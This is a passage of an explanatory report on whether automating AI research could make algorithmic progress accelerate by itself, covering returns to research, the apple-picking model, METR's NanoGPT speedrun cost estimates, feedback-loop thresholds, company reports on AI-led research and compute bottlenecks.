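| Tadepalli | Mainly running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

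Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the effort needed to sustain further growth by 2.3 at the chess estimate and by 1.44 at the estimate for language models. Most of the ranges include 1. Above that value, efficiency rises faster than the effort needed to sustain its growth, which becomes important once more efficient AI systems can supply some of the effort themselves.

The data are weak, as Tadepalli's estimate shows. He divides growth in efficiency of 0.92 a year by growth in research effort of 0.86. The efficiency figure combines four studies, one of them about computer vision, and the study he considers most relevant covers only April 2024 to November 2025. The research effort figure is based on staff counts at the leading companies, mostly since late 2022, and many of those staff are not researchers. Also, the ratio equals the return to research only when growth is steady. After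 a hiring boom, the extra researchers need time to affect efficiency growth, so a ratio measured too early will be too low.

Counting researchers also leaves out the computing power they use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include it by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. If a third of the money goes on staff, whose numbers grow 2.4-fold a year, and the rest on chips, which grow 3.3-fold, research effort roughly triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that it triples, although the companies do not publish their spending shares and the true figure may now be higher. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year too, which makes the return to research exactly 1.

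### How fast algorithms improve

The estimate behind that second tripling is old. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For the whole process, including the later stages of training, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5 times a year (Whitfill and two co-authors, 2025) and 10 times a year (Ho, February 2026).

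The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. Training a model to reason through mathematical problems can greatly improve its answers while hardly changing how well it predicts text. This raises an estimate that covers the whole training process but not one that covers only pretraining.

The usual method of measuring algorithmic progress also counts a good deal that has nothing to do with algorithms. Researchers seldom observe this progress directly. They estimate how much models would have improved from extra computing power alone, and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Economists estimate technological progress in the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. The remainder therefore includes any errors in the estimates of computing power, which have been uncertain since 2024. It also includes better training data.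 The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, some of the apparent improvement in methods comes from companies paying experts to write and check examples, and a rival that learned about this would still have to pay for its own examples.

A more basic problem is that there may be no single rate of algorithmic progress to measure, because the gains depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained old network designs with and without particular innovations and projected the results to the largest training runs. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help large models more than small ones contributed a factor of 2,700, most of it from the switch to the transformer. Improvements that help equally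 at every size contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year. They estimate that pretraining efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold a year for small models.

The 700-fold saving since 2019 in matching GPT-2 does not fit this pattern well. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, yet efficiency on that task rose about as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found at the frontier. This suggests that small models have more room for improvement than their progress up to 2023 implies. It does not refute Gundlach and colleagues, because the two results cover different periods, and people who keep working towards one small target may find savings that would not carry over to other small models.

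Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what would follow if large gains require large models. In it, capability equals computing power T multiplied by either algorithmic quality A or T, whichever is smaller. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until the project buys more chips. They also offer a more optimistic reading, in which researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies kept building larger models and had little reason to look for anything else. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Nobody has yet tested whether they would succeed.

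Estimates of the research effort needed for further progress depend heavily on how fast efficiency is rising, which is disputed. If research effort triples every year and efficiency rises 1.5-fold, r is about 0.4 and each doubling of efficiency requires 6.5 times the effort of the one before. If efficiency instead rises tenfold, r is about 2.1 and each doubling requires only 40 per cent more effort than the one before.

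### Low and high apples

The Jones model describes the state of research with a single number. Two projects with equally efficient algorithms face the same costs, even if one of them has used up its easy ideas and the other has overlooked them. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, separate easy ideas from hard ones. In their model possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but take time to find them. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, search more cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

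h · e^(−p·x − q·y) + (1−h) · e^(−p·x)

where h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x is spending on people and y is spending on agents. The numbers p and q are the rates at which people and agents find apples for a given amount of money. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can.

Suppose there are 1,000 apples, 400 of them low enough for agents to reach, and agents find those ten times as cheaply as people do. At first $1,000 buys four apples from agents and one from people. By the time the project has spent $179,000 on agents, only 67 low apples are left and $1,000 buys about two thirds of an apple from either, so the project should switch to people. Finding the same 333 apples with people alone would have cost $405,000, so the agents have saved the project $226,000. The authors write that "two agents are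 not as good as two humans," because running the agents again can't repeat this saving when most of the apples they could find are gone.

A new generation of agents that can find harder improvements then produces another one-off gain. The standard models instead imply that better AI permanently speeds up research. Even if Cunningham and Shetty are right, total progress might look smooth because companies release new agents so often. Their model also assumes that making one improvement never puts others within an agent's reach, which is probably too pessimistic. For example, when people invent a new network design, they create many new settings for an agent to tune.

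The reports that Cunningham and Shetty gathered mostly fit the model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy said that the improvements were real but not novel research. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, the AI-written changes that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1 per cent each, while Muon, a training method that people devised during the contest, saved 21 per cent. But people tend to publish their agents' successes and not their failures, so such reports are weak evidence of what an agent achieves on average or how much it costs.

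### The price of 1 per cent

METR (2026), the research group where Cunningham and Shetty work, measured the costs in that contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips, and anyone may propose a faster method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR investigated what this progress had cost. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records had taken about 140 hours in total and cut the training time by 9.8 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the related discussion, then raised the model's estimates by 58 per cent to match the contestants' own. The result was about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent reduction in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, halving the training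 time costs about $170,000.

Early in the contest, each 1 per cent improvement cost only about $200. Most of the early records used techniques that other researchers had developed, and METR estimates that original ideas took about eight times as much effort per 1 per cent improvement as borrowed ones. Much of the work for a company that is behind also consists of applying borrowed ideas, which takes less effort.

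Once the borrowed ideas had run out, the work needed for each improvement stopped rising. A 1 per cent improvement took about as much work when the record was a minute and a half as when it was three minutes, so β was close to zero over that range. The contestants said that good ideas were becoming scarcer but that their tools and intuition had improved, which may have made up for it. METR doubts that the work required would stay flat over a wider range, and its figures omit the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. Because the estimates rely on a few interviews and an AI model's guesses about the rest, the contest is only slight evidence against fishing out in general, though it does show that the work required need not rise at every step.

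METR then gave the same problem to AI agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds, and calculated each one's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its trials. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, saving about 1.5 per cent, though the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60 per cent of that saving.

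People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest by then, so the agents' contribution was small. The agents made quick gains at the start and very little progress afterwards, as the apple-picking model predicts. The dollar figures are much less reliable than this pattern. If 1 per cent of human progress costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also tested agents only on their own, although a person working with an agent may do better than either alone. The tested models are already old, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* lists Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 among those missing. It also reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 needs 26 per cent fewer steps for similar performance.

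### Why progress can still be fast

Progress can stay rapid even when each improvement takes much more effort than the last, if total research effort grows quickly enough. Chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers but still doubled the number of transistors on schedule. The leading AI companies have been expanding much faster than chip makers did. If the return to research is 1 and their research effort triples every year, algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, even though each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before.

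The same model implies that progress would slow sharply if research effort stopped growing. Suppose λ and β both equal 1, and efficiency has been tripling every year when effort levels off. Researchers would then add the same absolute amount of efficiency each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. After ten years algorithms would be 12 times as efficient, compared with 59,000 times if effort had continued to triple every year.

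In a race between companies, the relative size of their research efforts matters as well as how fast those efforts grow. Suppose two projects make all their own discoveries and triple their effort every year, but one always has twice the effort of the other. On a steady path efficiency is proportional to L^r, so the larger project's algorithms are twice as efficient if r is 1 and four times as efficient if r is 2. Its time lead is about seven and a half months in both cases, because that is how long the smaller project takes to reach the larger one's present effort, and with it the same efficiency. A project that always has twice its rival's research budget therefore keeps a constant time lead, which is shorter if the rival can copy some of its discoveries.

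## What changes when AI systems do the research

A company that relies on human researchers has to keep hiring people and buying them computing power to keep its algorithms improving at the same pace. If its AI systems do some of the research, each improvement also adds research effort without new hiring. Progress speeds up by itself if this extra effort more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists can state the exact condition for this, but the data for testing whether it holds are poor.

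### Once round the loop

Suppose researchers find a training recipe that raises algorithmic efficiency by 10 per cent. The company's next model, trained on the same chips, is then more capable, so the researchers hand it more of their work. It makes fewer mistakes when writing code for trials and detects failed training runs overnight, so the team completes more trials a day. Unless the next improvement is much harder to find than the last, the team finds it sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call this the *core feedback loop*.

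The Jones model shows how strong the loop has to be. In that model, efficiency grows at the rate L^λ / A^β, where L is research effort and A is efficiency. When A rises by 1 per cent, the remaining ideas become harder, which lowers the growth rate by β per cent. But capability also rises, by ε_C per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra capability adds ε_L per cent to research effort. The extra effort raises the growth rate by λ · ε_L · ε_C per cent. With no new staff or chips, growth therefore speeds up if λ · ε_L · ε_C is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β, and writing r for the return to research (λ/β), gives the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use for self-sustaining acceleration:

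r × ε_L × ε_C > 1

The product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research, the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, and the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency. If the two elasticities were 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the return to research would have to be above 2.5.

A weaker loop, in which the product P of the three terms is below 1, still speeds up research. If a company keeps adding people and chips at a pace that would by itself make its efficiency grow at a steady rate, the loop eventually multiplies that rate by 1/(1 − P). A product of 0.5 doubles the rate, and a product of 0.9 raises it tenfold. Outsiders might well call the tenfold case an explosion, but growth would slow again if the company stopped expanding.

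### Why full automation is not enough

I. J. Good took it for granted that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. In the economic models this depends on the return to research. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, consider AI systems that do research as well as people. As Ord explains, a company with a fixed stock of chips can then run twice as many AI researchers each time efficiency doubles. Its research effort is K · A, where K is computing power. Putting this into the Jones model gives a growth rate of

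K^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, even though AI does all the work. The condition for accelerating growth is therefore r > 1, as in Eth and Davidson (2025). The table applies this condition to some of the estimates from the previous section, assuming that λ is 1, the company buys no more chips and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

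| Return to research | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.83 (computer chess) | 15% longer | 21 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 (computer vision) | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 1.89 (language models) | 28% shorter | 3.5 years |

Full automation could still begin with a burst of progress, because the company might suddenly gain the equivalent of many thousands of extra researchers. The first doubling might then take weeks instead of a year. Davidson and Houlden (2025) combined this initial jump with the return to research and a guess at how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. If AI fully automates AI research, they thought it about 60 per cent likely that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year.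 They thought it about 20 per cent likely to produce more than ten years of progress in that time. These are personal judgements made with the help of a model, and they don't include the chance that full automation happens at all.

These models probably understate the effect of automation in one respect, because they assume that the company gets more AI researchers but never cleverer ones. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower limit on what might happen.

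Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek also include financial feedback loops. More capable AI earns a company more income, which it can spend on chips and data to make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of such loops add up. If the core loop has a strength of 0.6, the loop through training chips and data 0.3, and the loop through research chips 0.2, no single loop would sustain an acceleration, but together they come to 1.1, which would be enough. The financial loops are slower because companies must first earn the income and build the data centres.

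### The threshold in 2026

To apply their condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across models, 1 per cent more training compute goes with a score about 0.065 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same, and they define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, which makes the elasticity of capability 6.5. With a return to research of 1, the threshold for the remaining term is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent to meet the condition.

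To check this, suppose efficiency triples in a year, which raises the ECI score by about seven points. With a return to research of 1, the company needs three times as much research effort to keep up the pace. If better AI is to supply the whole increase, each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent (compounded continuously), so that seven points triple it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate what AI has contributed so far by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that such tools made engineers faster. By April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report on tests and risks published with the model).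 If productivity really rose fourfold over 16 points, the gain per point was ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent. This is below the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

### How firm the answer is

The calculations below use Cunningham and colleagues' formula but do not appear in their paper. The fourfold figure is the easiest to question, because technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey that the paper cites. A twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 per cent per point, which leaves the loop much further from the threshold.

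Changing the estimate of algorithmic progress has the opposite effect. The next table uses four of the published estimates and assumes, as before, that research effort triples every year. The last column gives the productivity gain over 16 points that would have been enough.

| Growth of efficiency per year | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
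| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

Another published estimate is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving the other inputs unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the reported 9 per cent, and reverses the conclusion. By this calculation, AI progress would already be speeding up by itself.

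The tenfold figure does not fit well with the rest of the data, however. At an elasticity of 6.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency should add about 15 ECI points a year, and the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute should add about ten more. Yet the 16-point gain between the two Claude models took more than a year. If training runs kept growing at that rate, the figures agree only if the elasticity is about 4.2 or less, and the threshold rises again to at least 11 per cent.

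Another reason to doubt the reversal is that a fourfold gain in people's productivity raises research effort by less than fourfold. Much of that effort is computing power for experiments, and writing code faster does not give engineers more of it. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3 per cent per ECI point.

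On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI was probably becoming more useful with each release. Suppose the gain rose from twofold to fourfold during the last four of the 16 points. The latest models would then have added about 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold even at the original estimate of algorithmic progress. So it is reasonable to think the loop was too weak in 2026, but the evidence is thin. AI's contribution might be anywhere from 3 to 17 per cent per point, and the threshold might be anywhere from 7 to 18 per cent.

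### When AI can do only some of the tasks

These calculations treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can improve in capability, by learning to do more of the tasks, or in efficiency, by getting more done per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. He shows that acceleration requires improvement in both.

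Suppose that research requires every task in fixed proportions and that AI can do half of them. The human researchers all move to the other half, which then has twice as many people per task. Research can therefore at most double, however cheap the AI becomes. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is tenfold. The limits are higher if a company can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far this is possible, they are roughly sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and 370-fold when it can do 90 per cent.

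Learning more tasks is not enough either. If a company's chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, an AI that learns new tasks only spreads those 1,000 over more kinds of work. Total research effort cannot exceed the human staff plus 1,000 until the AI becomes more efficient.

Each kind of improvement has its own return to research, and both returns must be above 1. The previous section's estimate of 1.07 is for efficiency. For capability, Tadepalli estimates 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. He bases this on METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the mix of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He attributes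 slightly under half of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

The weak point of this method is that it uses the time a task takes a person to measure how difficult the task is for AI. A senior researcher may take five minutes to decide which of two experiments to run, yet AI could learn to make that decision long after it has learned to write the code for both. If so, the method overestimates the return for capability.

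Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the published ranges, and progress accelerated by itself in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not a probability, because the ranges reflect disagreement between noisy studies of past AI development. The variation with efficiency growth is more informative. Acceleration never happened in the fifth of the draws with the slowest growth, but it happened in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Two quite different models therefore give an uncertain answer largely because nobody knows how fast efficiency is rising.

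### How long each round takes

In most of these models, an improvement feeds back into research at once, but in practice the company first has to design, train and test a new AI system. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the *generation time* and shows that it makes a great difference.

If a system improves continuously at a rate equal to the square of its capability, starting from 1, its capability becomes infinite after one unit of time. If it instead improves by the same rule once in each unit of time, its capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth accelerates rapidly, but capability is finite at every date. Ord proves that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time taken by each round of improvement shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

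Ord thinks this very unlikely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but a better training method takes months to find and try, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. The quick changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would soon run out. He therefore finds it plausible that rounds would get shorter until something, such as the time a training run takes, kept them from getting any shorter. Growth would speed up while the rounds were getting shorter, then continue at a steady but much higher rate before levelling off near some limit.

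The steady rate could still be very high. If each round makes a system 10 per cent better, four rounds over a year improve it by a factor of about 1.5, and weekly rounds improve it by a factor of about 142. How short the rounds become matters much more to a company's rivals than whether a growth equation reaches infinity.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes AI self-improvement with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is the gain in research productivity from a better AI, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives the company's reviews and tests and gets into the next model, divided by the increase in research difficulty. For example, if a small improvement in AI raises productivity by 3 per cent, half of this gain survives, and the remaining research becomes 2 per cent harder, the number is 0.75 and the benefit fades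 from one round to the next. If quicker reviews let 80 per cent of the gain through, the number rises to 1.2 and the benefit grows. A company could therefore cross the threshold of 1 by reorganising its staff, without a better model.

More staff and chips speed up a company's research, but they don't change this number in Burtsev's basic model. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that a company has crossed the threshold, and a company that has just crossed it may see little difference at first. The length of a round also limits how fast the benefit can grow. With a number of 1.2 and rounds of six months, the benefit can grow by at most 44 per cent a year, however large the research effort. With rounds of six weeks, it could grow almost fivefold a year.

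Burtsev's model also allows for several companies. Suppose two companies each have a loop with a strength of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers or staff who change jobs. The combined strength is 1.1, so the two speed up together although neither could alone. This resembles Hanson's 2008 argument that the whole field would accelerate by trading improvements.

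### Narrow skills and growth spurts

An AI can become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the *narrow* capability to find better algorithms from the *broad* capabilities that are useful in the rest of the economy. The core feedback loop depends only on the narrow kind. A trial shows within hours whether a new recipe trains a model faster, and computer programs and mathematical proofs are also fairly easy to check. Finding out whether a business strategy worked takes far longer. AI progress might therefore accelerate in programming and mathematics but continue at its old pace in work whose quality is hard to judge.

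Ord makes a similar point about efficiency. Even with unlimited computing power, today's training methods might not produce a system that does well in fields where nobody has a clear way to rate its answers. A project could then have far more efficient algorithms than its rivals but sell a product only slightly better than theirs.

An acceleration can also be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a *growth spurt*. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and that AI is good at improving only the second. If it makes the second process ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. A further tenfold gain brings it to $50.5 million. After that, even a perfect AI could save at most another $0.5 million, unless it can also improve the first process. Some processes also have a limit to how much they can improve. For example,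 software that already gets half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote so much of Anthropic's code that human review became the bottleneck. The acceleration may resume if AI learns to review code reliably. In Burtsev's model, an acceleration also ends once the ideas within one approach become too hard to find, and a new type of AI design could restart it.

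### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about their own research than any other company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet." Its published figures mostly concern work that people still direct.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude "leads". Favaro and Wright divided the company's research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far Claude had automated it (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, 2026). Tadepalli notes that the company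 published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise.

The increase in six months is striking, but doing 26 per cent of the work is very different from contributing 26 per cent of the progress. If Claude's share took no staff time and the rest took as long as before, the staff would get through about 35 per cent more work. Progress would increase by less than that if Claude led the less important tasks, or if the staff were waiting for computing power anyway.

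Anthropic did not conclude that AI had doubled its pace. It estimated that doubling overall progress would require productivity gains "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than those it observed with Mythos. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes this estimate and strongly disagrees with it. It guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough to double progress, and doubts that Mythos had really made them four times as productive. The two estimates imply different elasticities of progress with respect to researchers' productivity. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain, the elasticity is about 0.19, and a true fourfold gain speeds up progress by 30 per cent. If a fivefold gain is enough, the elasticity is about 0.43, and the same fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 80 per cent.

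There is good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Companies still rely on such estimates. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic based its assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model was too capable for most of its tests to measure. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a comparison of research decisions in which Mythos did better than Anthropic's researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. The comparison at least concerns judgement, which productivity surveys and counts of code mostly miss.

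OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI output a day, at the prices the company charges its customers. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour its research staff worked.

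That last figure measures running time, so it doesn't show that AI already did three quarters of the work. One agent that runs day and night counts as three workdays, whether or not it produces anything useful. OpenAI also reports that researchers had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers each ran more experiments than ever before, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. The company says the agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, but it expects overall progress to rise less than these measures because the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly hold up the rest.

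OpenAI had earlier said that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less, and may still be small. If the company now spends much more on AI systems that do research, its research effort may be growing much faster than the threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues assumed. In that case, the same growth in efficiency implies a lower return to research and a higher threshold.

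Cunningham and colleagues summarise two of the studies in which researchers outside the companies tested parts of the process. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si and colleagues, 2025) found that research ideas from large language models (LLMs) received high ratings compared with people's, though a high rating does not show that an idea would work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) drew on four attempts to have AI do research on its own, and found weaknesses both in carrying out the work and in taste, the judgement of what is worth trying. Both studies came out before Mythos, but the system cards for Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also give mixed results. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they seldom solved complex debugging problems.

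*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Nearly all of it comes from what AI companies choose to publish. CSET adds that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

Forecasters have tried to estimate how likely AI progress is to accelerate. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help will exist by the end of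 2028. These forecasts were made nine months apart and answer different questions, so they do not necessarily conflict. A company could have such a system and still take longer to build each successor than the last if its return to research is below 1.

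## Computing power as a limit and as an advantage

A company that automates its research gets more ideas, but it still has to find out which of them work. Researchers can rarely tell from a description whether a new training recipe beats the old one, so they train a model with each and compare the results. Most changes don't help. Karpathy's agent, for example, tried about 700 and kept about 20. If AI systems produce a hundred times as many ideas and the company has no more chips to test them on, most of those ideas will have to wait to be tested.

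Trials on small models are the cheapest, but their results can mislead because some improvements help large models far more than small ones. For example, one training recipe might save 10 per cent of the computation in a small model but nothing in a model a thousand times larger, while another saves nothing in the small model but 30 per cent in the large one. A team that tested only small models would choose the wrong recipe. Teams therefore run trials at several sizes and extrapolate, and before an expensive final training run they want some trials close to full size. Those large trials cost more each time frontier models grow.

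### How far labour can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the relationship with a standard economic formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is computing power used for experiments, L is research labour (by people or AI), and γ is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily a project can replace one input with the other. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, so each is of little use without the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

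Suppose γ is 0.5 and a project starts with one unit each of labour and chips. AI then multiplies the project's labour by 100 while its stock of chips stays the same. If σ is 2, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.5, and research effort rises to (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30 times its old level. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98 times its old level.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 |
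|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

With σ at 0.5, the project can never do more than double its research effort, however many AI researchers it runs.

This changes the condition under which fully automated research accelerates by itself. The earlier condition, that the return to research r is above 1, holds if labour and computing power are substitutes. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1. If labour and computing power have equal weights, r must therefore be above 2, higher than any of the central estimates for software. If σ is below 1, research accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

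### Two estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. If they do, then when computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to staff, a company will use σ per cent more of it per employee.

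Their baseline model gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ. In the example above, a hundredfold increase in labour would then raise research effort about 35-fold. Their alternative model replaces raw computing power with the number of trials a company can run near the size of its frontier models, and gives an estimate of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large trials.

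The estimates conflict because computing power became cheaper while large trials became more expensive. If the price of computing power halves and the largest training run grows tenfold, a full-size trial costs five times as much. The companies in the data spent a growing share of their money on computing power. If this spending is treated as buying computing power at a falling price, they were replacing staff with it, but if it is treated as buying trials at a rising price, they apparently could not do without the trials.

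The near-zero estimate deserves less weight than its precision suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of full-size trials in advance, so they cannot use the data to measure how companies respond when that number changes. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The baseline result is not very firm either. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. A value of 0.89 makes the two inputs complements, but research effort in the example could still grow about 300-fold before reaching the limit. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

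### Getting more from each trial

Extra researchers might save computing power by choosing and designing trials better. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 trials a month and one idea in 20 works, so it finds five improvements. If AI researchers screen the ideas well enough that one in four works, the company finds 25 with the same chips. Even without better screening, stopping hopeless trials after a tenth of their planned length would let the company test almost seven times as many ideas with the same computing power. But these savings are limited, since even perfect screening would yield only 100 improvements from 100 full trials.

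Better extrapolation could save more. If a trial at a thousandth of full size accurately predicts the full-size result, a company can run 1,000 trials with the computing power of one full-size trial. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving like this leaves their condition for an explosion unchanged. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller trials.

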